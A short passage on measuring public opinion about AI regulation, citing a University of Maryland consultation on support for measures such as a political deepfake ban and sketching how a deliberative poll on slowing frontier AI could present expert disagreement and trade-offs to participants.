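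A questionnaire can cheaply give people some information before asking their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland explains the case for AI and the concerns about it before asking about possible regulations. It found that support for two AI measures, including a ban on deepfakes in political campaigns, had stayed within a few points of 84% and 83% since 2024. Such stable answers look more like considered opinions, although these measures are fairly easy to support.

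In a deliberative poll on slowing frontier AI, the briefing would be the hardest part to write, because it would have to explain the chance of catastrophe when experts disagree about it. The organisers could have worried and sceptical researchers each write their own case and check the other's. They should also make the trade-offs of each option clear, for example by asking whether participants would accept new treatments arriving two years later in return for two more years of safety research, and whether they would still accept this if China did not slow down.
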